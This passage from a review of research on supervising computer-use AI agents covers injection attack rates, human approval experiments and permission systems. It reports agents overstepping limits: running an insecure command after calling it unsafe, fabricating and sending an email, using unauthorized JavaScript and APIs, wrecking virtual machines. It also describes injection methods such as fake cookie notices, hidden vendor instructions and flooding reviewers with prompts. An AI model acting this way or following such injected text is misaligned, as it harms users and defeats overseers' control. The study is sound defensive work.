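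Wu and colleagues also counted how many steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn a disturbed run into the undisturbed one. Even when both runs succeeded, the number of changes averaged 81% of the length of the undisturbed run. An employer who approved an agent after watching one successful demonstration should therefore not expect it to follow the same path next time, and an alarm triggered by any change in the path would go off constantly.

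For the other study, *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 tasks that an agent should question because they become harmful in context, leave out something important, or make no sense. In one, the agent is told to copy a text file into a comment on a colleague's post, but the file contains a death threat. In another, it is told to run "a script" that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts and one of them deletes everything. In a third, it is told to protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them.

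The researchers call the tendency to press on regardless "blind goal-directedness". Across nine models, the agents showed it in 80.8% of tasks on average and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 showed it least often, in 63.3% of tasks, while GPT-5 showed it in 85.5%. These models are now several generations old. The researchers refined the tasks through pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often it occurs in normal use.

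A supervisor can learn more from the individual failures than from the average. In one run, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access was insecure, named a safer setting, and then typed the insecure command anyway. Someone who read only its reasoning would have thought the model had avoided the danger. In another task, the user asked for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (disk space used as extra memory) on a disk far too small for it. After failing in the graphical disk tool, agents switched to terminal commands and sometimes damaged the virtual machine so badly that it could no longer start. A guard that watched only the disk tool's window would have missed those commands.

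Shayegani and colleagues found agents that focused so much on where to click that they ignored what they were clicking on. The study contains some evidence that the screen did not cause this. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images and received only a text description of the screen, kept going in 95.5% of the tasks, more than any other model. Extra instructions helped some models a great deal. Telling agents to pause and reflect before each step cut the rate for Claude Opus 4 from 63.3% to 21.1%, though the average across models fell only to 61.4%.

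Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a February report on the model's abilities and risks, comes closer to comparing interfaces. Anthropic altered desktop environments to make the intended solution to a task impossible, then checked whether the model would use workarounds that the user had not authorized. When asked to forward an email that did not exist, the model sometimes wrote one using invented information and sent it. When a web page was broken, it frequently ran JavaScript or used an API that the page had exposed by accident, despite instructions to use only the graphical interface. Instructions like those Zhou and colleagues relied on therefore do not dependably keep agents to one interface.

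Anthropic reported that better prompting reduced this over-eagerness when Opus 4.6 worked on code, but not when it used a graphical interface. In a small pilot test on a desktop, the model also helped with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations, such as entering instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Anthropic concluded that its standard safety training was probably less effective in graphical settings. This suggests that agents using screens may be riskier partly because developers have trained them less thoroughly for that setting. But the evidence is thin because the coding and desktop tests used different tasks, and a text-only conversation is not the same as a coded interface.

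Later results suggest improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) reports results on 112 harmful tasks in which the model had both graphical and command-line tools. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the time and Opus 4.8 refused 81.70%. Because both kinds of tools were available, these figures cannot show which interface was weaker.

### Prompt injection in Claude Opus 4.6

The best-known numbers in the argument about screens come from tests of prompt injection. These tests usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. When an attacker gets many attempts, the rate is instead the share of the attacker's goals achieved at least once.

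Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in coding and desktop environments with Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that improves with experience. In the coding environments, no attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts at each goal and no added safeguards. On the desktop, with the model's longer reasoning mode on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and Shade achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards, mainly classifiers that detect likely injections and warn the model, lowered these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

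Anthropic and Gray Swan prepared a stronger attacker for the desktop test because the previous model, Opus 4.5, had already reduced the original desktop attacker's success rate to zero in the longer reasoning mode. Opus 4.6 also had a rate of 0% against the original attacker with longer reasoning, so much of the apparent gap between 0% and 78.6% comes from the stronger attacker. The card does not support VentureBeat's description of this as moving "that same attack" from a coding environment to a graphical one.

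The table sets these results beside two other tests in the same card. All are for Opus 4.6 without added safeguards.

| Interface and attacker | Attempts per goal or scenario | Success rate, longer reasoning | Success rate, standard mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Shade | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Desktop, original Shade attacker | 200 | 0% | 7.14% |
| Desktop, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 78.6% | 85.7% |
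| Browser, Anthropic's own attacker | 10 | 2.06% | 2.83% |
| Tool calls, Gray Swan's collection of proven attacks | 100 | 21.7% | 14.8% |

The tool-call results differ from the coding results, and the browser results differ from the desktop results, so the tests do not show that coded interfaces are safe and screens dangerous. The browser agent, which received pages as screenshots or as text, had a lower rate than the agent that used tool calls, but its attacker had only a tenth as many attempts. The order of the rows reflects differences between the tests at least as much as differences between the interfaces.

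The desktop test was probably small as well. Every 200-attempt figure in Anthropic's desktop results is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 goals and that 78.6% means 11 of them. On that reading, the safeguards protected three more goals. The attacks also worked unevenly across goals. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed against every goal, yet all 200 failed against some. Multiplying the single-attempt rate by the number of attacks a company expects would therefore give a badly misleading forecast.

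Anthropic adds that the desktop attacker was tuned against Claude, that the agent could always find the planted instructions, and that the scenarios were simpler than real work. It expects attacks to succeed less often in actual use. That expectation is reasonable, but the result still shows that a determined attacker could often succeed.

The rates for earlier models in the same card give a better idea of why coding did so well. These rates are after 200 attempts in standard mode, without safeguards, and with the stronger attacker on the desktop.

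| Model | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 85.7% |

Sonnet 4.5 was nearly as vulnerable in coding environments as on the desktop, and on a single attempt it was more vulnerable in coding environments (31.6% against 19.0%). Working with code had not protected this older model. The gap between the two settings opened with newer models, because coding results improved enormously while desktop results hardly changed. The newer models had most likely become better at resisting attacks in coding work, and similar progress may be possible on the desktop.

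### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

*Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong about that model's system card, notes some backsliding on prompt injection and computer use. It suggests that Anthropic had probably removed training on such situations because the training encouraged dishonesty. If so, resistance to injection depends on training choices that can change between releases, so an employer cannot assume that an upgrade will preserve it.

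Opus 5 reversed the decline. Anthropic found it more robust than Opus 4.8 in tool use and, by a larger margin, in coding, desktop use and browser use. The change is clearest for browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing the card, reports a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios, which matches Opus 4.6's result in coding five months earlier. The browser test for Opus 4.6 had 389 scenarios, so the two models' browser results come from different sets.

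The July card also introduced a benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and tool use, with 1,130 attacks chosen because they had worked on several models. An attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. The rate was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards, but it ran the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards.

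This benchmark combines the interfaces into one score, so it cannot show whether screens are still the weak point. It does show that the same set of attacks was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. A company that changed an agent's model while moving it from the screen to an API could easily mistake the model's effect for the interface's.

Some of the improvement may also come from how the tests work. In the coding test for Opus 5, Shade practised on earlier models before attacking the new one, so a low rate there shows resistance to attacks developed against its predecessors. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 itself might do better. The choice of attacker can make a large difference. When Anthropic replaced its original desktop attacker, the new one succeeded on most goals against a model that had scored 0% against the old one.

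### Why the rates for different interfaces are hard to compare

Even with the same model and attacker, the actions available to the agent would affect the test result. Anthropic points out that a browser agent can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and that an attacker could exploit all of these. If a test counts completed harmful actions, an attack may therefore count as a success against a browser agent and a failure against an agent with one narrow tool, even if the injected instruction misled both.

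The tests also count different things. Anthropic's browser rate for Opus 4.6 leaves out injections the agent never saw, while its desktop scenarios ensured that the agent could always find the injection. The pressure on the model differs too, because the browser figure covers ten attempts and the desktop figure covers 200. The agents also do different work in each environment. A coding agent may meet an instruction that looks out of place in a program file, while a desktop agent may meet one in an email, where requests are normal.

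Aggarwal and Welleck's method could remove most of these differences. Researchers could build one small application in two versions, and have the same model operate one through buttons and the other through calls. They could put the same hostile sentence into what the model reads, as an image in the button version and as text in the other. If the attacker and the number of attempts were also the same, any remaining gap between the versions would be due to the form of the interface. Researchers could then add operations to both versions and measure how much more harm a successful attack can do.

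## Experiments with people who approve and watch agents

In several recent experiments, people approved an agent's actions, watched it work or checked what it had done. Such experiments can show whether a supervisor would notice a misplaced click or a forgotten constraint, which tests of agents alone cannot. Most are small, and none had the same people judge the same effects both as clicks and as coded calls. They are therefore better evidence of how well people supervise agents in general than of whether screens make supervision harder.

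### Approving a plan and approving single steps

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study with 48 participants on the live web. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how engaged they kept the person. Some relied on a plan of the task. Magentic-UI, a research interface from Microsoft, uses this kind of planning. The agent proposes a list of steps, and the user can edit them before anything runs.

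Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but participants were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones that occurred. Across all four strategies, the choice of strategy affected how many problems participants encountered more reliably than it affected their ability to correct problems they could see. Participants' accounts suggest that they needed to recognize when a risky moment required a decision, in addition to having the controls to intervene.

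Even a good plan can leave this difficulty in place. In the GitHub job, a user who reads "open payroll, add Dana, give her read access" can correct a wrong repository before the agent starts, but can't tell from the plan that the agent later selected "Admin" instead of "Read". The user could catch that mistake when approving the final action. Zhu and Cai make the same point about coded agents, where someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument.

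People seem to object to plans more often than to single requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This is weak evidence that people check plans more carefully, since a programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, and most permission requests are probably harmless.

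### Watching an agent on deceptive websites

Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate the user, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built websites containing 16 dark patterns, one per task, and recruited 22 people without telling them what the study was about. Each person did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI. For the oversight tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator's screen beside its written plan. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

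Participants avoided ten of the 16 patterns more often when overseeing Operator than when working alone, and two less often. Everyone avoided the other four in both conditions. The paper's text reports 14 improvements, which seems to include these four ties. Each avoidance rate is based on about a dozen people, so the small differences mean little.

Some of the gain probably came from Operator itself. In an earlier phase without supervisors, it avoided eleven of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On the eleven it had avoided, more than 90% of the supervised attempts also avoided the manipulation. The supervisor's judgment probably mattered most on the other five.

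| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings preselected against the user's interest | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only appears compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Averaged over these five, avoidance rose from 33% to 54%, largely because participants were cautious. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulations they had not identified. A supervisor at work who did the same would leave the job unfinished.

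People also looked at less when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several examined only the product Operator selected or the one tab it opened. Eight described switching between the plan and the screen and often missing actions while doing so, and thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues' participants could follow the agent's clicks, but trying to interpret them took attention away from the page, which qualifies the argument that graphical agents are easier to supervise because every click is visible.

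The recordings kept Operator's behaviour the same for every participant. Participants could object to an action, but the recordings prevented them from taking the mouse and correcting it, so the study provides little evidence about whether people can intervene in time.

### Checking the trace afterwards

Supervisors who do other work while an agent runs have to judge the result from its trace (the list of steps, explanations and screenshots it leaves behind). *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

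In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth ticket price that it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another task was to order a pizza. One participant, who also asked for side dishes, read in the trace that the cart contained three items and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained two.

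The second study tried three shorter presentations of a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a text summary with links to evidence, and a "specification" that listed which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. The study used different tasks for each presentation, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants' written explanations are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently, had the lowest detection rate.

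For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots, and compared this new display with the ordinary one. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgments came from participants wrongly rejecting fewer right answers with the new display.

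Participants who missed an error were also more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7, versus 3.6 without it). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that its green check marks contributed. They made the check marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark. With only 12 participants, even the time saving could be due to chance.

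### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest experiment used coding commands instead of screens. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a study, who understood it to be about coding. In a test environment, they answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

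Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode, the company's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone, and let 110 through.

Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session. The testers' decline may reflect fatigue, or those who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start.

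The artificial setting could also have skewed the result in either direction. Testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than a developer working alone.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many of its customers. Auto mode is designed to stop irreversible and destructive actions, so it should handle clearly dangerous commands best. The announcement also does not report how often testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

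These objections probably don't explain a gap of 75 percentage points. But it is still unclear how auto mode compares with people on subtler requests, and how much useful work it blocks. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service. Those reviews will help only if users read far more carefully than the testers did.

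### How scrutiny fades and returns

People also stop looking closely for reasons other than long queues of prompts. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had a defect that made the visible checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but didn't make those checks fail.

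Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One program, meant to total a member's charges, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero. In five cases across the study, participants produced output that revealed a defect but did not recognize what it meant.

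A visible failure seemed to revive people's attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of the 11 that came after a failure followed by a single correct task. The second group had only six people, so the difference is at most a hint that one success can be enough to make a supervisor relax.

Participants did improve over the session, however. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They may simply have learned what kind of defect to expect. Even so, the improvement is a reason to give reviewers feedback on what they have missed, which ordinary approval prompts don't include.

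### When more prompts catch fewer dangerous actions

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. In the model, sending more actions to the reviewer at first makes the system safer, because more of the dangerous ones get a human check. Past a certain point it makes the system less safe, because the reviewer's judgment deteriorates. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests and slipping in a malicious one. Researchers still have to test on people whether safety rises and then falls in this way.

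Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, and ten of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. As in Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocks 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 prompts and 5% of those that come later. Any action without a prompt runs automatically.

If the harness prompts the reviewer about all 200 actions, the first 50 prompts contain 2.5 dangerous actions on average, and the reviewer blocks 2.5 × 0.17 = 0.425 of them. The other 150 contain 7.5, and the reviewer blocks 7.5 × 0.05 = 0.375. The expected total is 0.8 dangerous actions blocked. The table compares this with two ways of prompting only 40 times.

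| Which actions prompt the reviewer | Prompts | Dangerous actions among them | Expected number blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 200 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Those that a good filter selects | 40 | 8 | 1.36 |
| A random selection | 40 | 2 | 0.34 |

With the good filter, the reviewer answers a fifth as many prompts as when asked about everything and blocks 70% more dangerous actions. A filter has to send the reviewer at least five of the ten dangerous actions to do better than asking about everything. Choosing prompts at random does worse than both the good filter and asking about everything. Even in the best case, more than eight of the ten dangerous actions go ahead.

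A good filter also requires some agreement about what counts as dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports that reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

One experiment suggests that reducing the number of approval requests may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, a model allowed eight legitimate actions automatically and left the other ten, including all seven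 that overreached, for people to decide.

The group with fewer prompts blocked 53.9% of the overreach, and the group asked to approve every action blocked 59.6%. If fatigue had been the main problem, the group with fewer prompts should have blocked more. But answering 18 prompts took little more than two minutes, which may be too short to tire anyone, so the result does not rule out that people block less after 50 prompts.

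Participants probably did not see some of the approvals as mistakes. Among those asked about every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome. Only 35% let it read private messages.

### Setting rules in advance

A third group in Yan's experiment set rules before the day began. Each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. This group blocked about 40% of overreach, the least of any group.

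Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and people approved the other 133 when the agent asked. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. The other groups approved 40% and 46% of the same actions. The experiment cannot explain the difference, partly because this group saw prompts only for actions covered by their own "ask" rules.

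Both actions that accessed private information were overreach, so the stricter rule "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants could not have known this when they wrote the rule. Least privilege has the same problem when nobody can list a task's needs beforehand. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much protection they had.

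### What the prompt tells the reviewer

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave people the same decision but varied what they saw before making it. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the user's restriction.

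Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, with 20 people using each version of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| All of the above, the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
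| The same facts, organized around the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the first and second rows is the most directly relevant to coded interfaces, because a coded call provides exact arguments and a bare click does not. People who saw the arguments approved fewer unsafe requests, but they still approved 43%, because in most of the unsafe cases the evidence was in earlier steps, not in the call. The last version stated the consequence in a sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and linked it to the events behind it. Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain: 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

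A call can also be unclear by itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for `python3 setup.py`. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

Better prompts take 33 seconds each, so using them to approve every tool call in an average OSWorld 2.0 task would take almost three hours. A company could realistically use them only for the few actions that matter most.

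The rarity of dangerous requests may matter as much as how the prompt presents them. Half of the requests in this experiment were malicious, and people blocked between 45% and 76% of them. In Yan's experiment, seven of 18 actions overreached, and the two groups without rules blocked 54% and 60% of those. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command per session and blocked it 14% of the time. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to rarity alone, but Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare. Their approval rates should not be used as forecasts for an office where nearly every request is legitimate.

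### The missing comparison of clicks and calls

To test the central question, researchers could ask reviewers to judge the same set of account changes like Dana's, each shown either as the final click, with the screenshots leading up to it, or as the API request. Each reviewer would see some changes as clicks and others as requests, and the researchers would swap the forms between reviewers. The agent would have the same permissions in both forms, so that their breadth could not affect the result. A third form could state the effect in words, such as "Dana will be able to read payroll". If reviewers judged this sentence equally well whichever interface the agent used, the remedy would be a better prompt rather than a different kind of agent.

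The choice of planted errors could decide the outcome, so some would need to be hard to see in each form, such as an "Admin" role selected one step before the final click, or an API request missing its "permission" line.

The errors should also be rare, so the experiment has to be large. To distinguish a catch rate of 15% from one of 25% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 250 independent judgments of planted errors for each form. If each reviewer encountered only one error, as in the study of coding commands, the experiment would need about 500 reviewers for two forms and 750 for three.

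Zhu and Cai say that tests of oversight should measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery. Here, that would mean recording whether reviewers stop the wrong grants and allow the right ones, whether they correct the role or abandon the job, how long they take, how demanding they find it, and whether they can undo a grant they should have refused. Reviewers should also say what they expect their approval to change, because people in the dark-patterns study often avoided a manipulation without understanding it.

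A separate group should watch all nine actions in the dialog as they happen, so researchers can count how many people stop a mistake before the last click.

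## Permission systems: designs, proofs and tests

Supervisors miss many harmful actions even when every action needs their approval, so safety depends heavily on limits that software enforces automatically. The coarsest limits restrict where an agent can go, and the finest check each change before it happens. Finer limits can stop more harm while allowing more useful work, but enforcing them requires information about an action's effect, which a click alone does not provide.

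### Sandboxes, separate accounts and lists of allowed sites

As long as a sandbox contains the agent, the agent can wreck its virtual machine, as some did in the swap-partition task, without damaging the real computer. But a sandbox gives little protection against effects elsewhere. When an agent in a sandboxed browser clicks "Add dana-k to payroll", the change happens on GitHub's servers, and deleting the virtual machine does not reverse it.

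Giving the agent a separate account with rights over payroll alone limits its remote effects, because GitHub enforces those rights whether the agent clicks, runs a command or calls the API. This is the simplest protection against an agent that switches between these routes. But the agent can still make Dana an administrator of payroll, because GitHub does not separate the right to add a reader from the right to add an administrator.

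Employers can also limit an agent to a list of approved sites and applications. If only GitHub is on the list, an injected instruction cannot send the agent to the user's email. But GitHub hosts text written by strangers and offers many ways to publish, so an attacker could plant an instruction in an issue and have the agent copy confidential code into a public repository without opening another site. A single list is also unlikely to suit everyone. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule would be too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel agency and too permissive for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport number.

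A filter for browser agents can inspect the traffic to an allowed site. CeLLMate, for example, applies rules to the requests that a browser sends to web servers. The ninth click in Dana's dialog would normally produce such a request, and a rule could check the role in it even though the click contained only coordinates. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which discusses CeLLMate, points out that this approach is hard to extend to desktop agents, because clicks in ordinary programs and system dialogs do not pass through a comparable layer.

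Gong and colleagues object that sandboxes and filters usually allow or forbid an operation regardless of the circumstances, so an employer whose agent sometimes has to delete files must permit every deletion or none.

### CSAgent: rules that depend on the task

Gong and colleagues designed CSAgent to base permissions on the user's request and the state of the computer. It treats every tool call, command or button press as a function, and sorts functions into three classes. Normal functions, such as reading the system time, always run. Dangerous functions, such as resetting the system, need the user's explicit authorization. Conditional functions, such as sending an email, run only if they satisfy the rules for the user's purpose.

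For example, if the user asked the agent to write and send a new email, the user must have specified the recipients and the text must be final. If the user asked for automatic replies, the incoming message must warrant a reply, and the agent's answer must contain no sensitive information. Each rule compares a current value with a fixed value or another current value. A rule for Dana's grant in the same format could require the repository and account to match the user's request and the role to be "Read".

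A language model drafts these rules before anyone uses the agent, and developers can then correct them. Gong and colleagues prefer this to having the model write rules during each task, partly because models are inconsistent. When a model wrote rules for the same function several times, the versions had an average similarity of only 0.76, even at the setting that minimizes randomness.

Graphical programs usually lack specifications, so the model works from their source code instead. It finds the event handlers behind the controls, and analysis software traces what each handler does. When the agent later clicks, CSAgent looks up the control at those coordinates, finds the corresponding function and applies its rules. CSAgent can therefore identify what the click does without relying on the agent's explanation.

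Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three benchmarks, one for each kind of interface.

| Benchmark | Interface | What the test presented | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool calls | Prompt injections against a working agent | 1.97% (47.18% without protection) |
| AgentBench | Command line | Actions that did not match the user's request | 0.11% |
| AndroidWorld | Phone screen | Actions that did not match the user's request | 1.21% |

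The researchers summarize these results as stopping more than 99.36% of attacks. That figure uses the geometric mean of the three rates, 0.64%, while the ordinary average is 1.10%. A more serious problem is that only the AgentDojo test involved attacks on a working agent. In the other two, the researchers paired requests with unsuitable actions and counted how many CSAgent allowed. The phone result shows that the rules block most mismatched actions on a screen, but it is weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who studies them and looks for an action they allow.

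With CSAgent, agents lost less than 5% of their usefulness on the command-line and phone benchmarks, but they lost much more on AgentDojo. When under attack there, they completed 35.5% of their original tasks, compared with 53.8% without CSAgent. In the tasks set in the messaging service Slack, the rate fell from 64.8% to 18.1%. CSAgent treated the web and email as untrusted and blocked actions that depended on them, and the researchers ended a task at the first block. In real use, CSAgent could ask the user instead, which would save some of those tasks but bring back the approval prompts that people answer poorly.

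Gong and colleagues also prove that CSAgent never runs an unsafe operation. They count a conditional function as safe if it satisfies its rules, and assume that those rules capture every necessary condition. The proof therefore shows that a correctly working checker enforces the rules, but not that the rules are right. The assumption is hard to meet for the phone applications, which averaged about 150 sets of rules each. These applications were all open source. An employer who wanted similar rules for a closed accounting program would need its vendor to write them or share the code.

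### Fixing the plan before the agent reads the screen

CSAgent checks an action after the agent has chosen it. Foerster and colleagues try to keep hostile text from influencing the choice by dividing the agent into two models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task, with branches for the situations that might arise. The second model examines the screen but can only return details the program requests, such as where a button is or whether a login page is open. Text on the screen cannot add steps to the program because the planner never receives that text.

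This is much harder with screens than with tool calls. Such programs averaged 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo's tool-calling tasks, but 213 lines and 40 branches for desktop tasks. About half of the steps in the desktop programs were fallbacks that did not run. Foerster and colleagues note that a user could inspect the plan before it starts, but few users could judge 213 lines of code.

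Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, but that figure is based on five attempts at each task. They tested the design on 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. With it, the first attempt succeeded on 31 tasks (28.4%), and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 62 (56.9%). In real use, someone would have to recognize the successful attempt and undo the effects of the others, which is not always possible with payments or emails.

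An attacker can also deceive the model that reads the screen. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program was set up to handle a real cookie notice, so it used the model to find where to click and followed the attacker's link. They tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having another model check the answer, but versions of the attack defeated both. The attacker could change where one of the plan's clicks landed but could not add a step to the plan.

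Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, demonstrated the same weakness on a forum. The agent had to upvote a particular post, and hostile content on the page made it downvote a different one in four of five runs. To address this, their system, Secure-CUA, hides untrusted parts of the page from both the model that chooses an action and the model that locates the control.

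Suppose the agent has to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, but the review contains an instruction to paste it into the Title field. Secure-CUA first covers the review with a labelled placeholder. A model then uses the masked page to write a short program for the next action only, which fetches the review and types it into Description. An isolated model fetches the text, and the program handles it as a value that the other models cannot read. Another model locates the Description field on the masked page before the system inserts the text, so the review supplies the text but cannot affect where it is typed. Because the system writes a new program for each action, it can adapt to screens that nobody predicted.

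Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their design limits how the agent uses an answer but does not guarantee that the answer is correct. If the agent had to read an issue to learn whom to add to payroll, the program could fix the role as "Read" and take only the account name from the issue. A hostile issue could not change the role to "Admin", but it could still supply the wrong account.

Secure-CUA was tested with three models on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, with five runs of each task. It completed 53.55% of tasks, compared with 55.12% for the same models without protection and 13.17% for Foerster and colleagues' design. The last comparison is somewhat unfair, because the older design always used GPT-5, a 2025 model, as its planner, while Secure-CUA planned with models from 2026. Protection lowered the average completion rate only slightly, but its effect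 varied widely between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better with it on all four websites, by as much as 20.4 percentage points, while Claude Opus 5 lost up to 13.4 points. Secure-CUA took an average of 426 seconds per task, about three times as long as an unprotected agent.

These runs contained no attackers. The case for Secure-CUA's security is a proof that if untrusted content cannot improperly influence the choice of action or the location of the click at any step, it cannot do so over a whole run. The proof assumes that the system has correctly marked everything an attacker could control. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the marking rules by hand for the four websites. If such rules missed one place where strangers can insert text, such as a display name in an otherwise trusted menu, the guarantee would not apply.

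### Checking the effect, whichever route the agent takes

Permission checks on an agent's clicks do not help if the agent can get the same result from a command line. The cross-interface protocol that Zhu and Wang published in October 2026 therefore checks the effect of an action, whichever interface the agent uses. It would work as follows for Dana's access to payroll.

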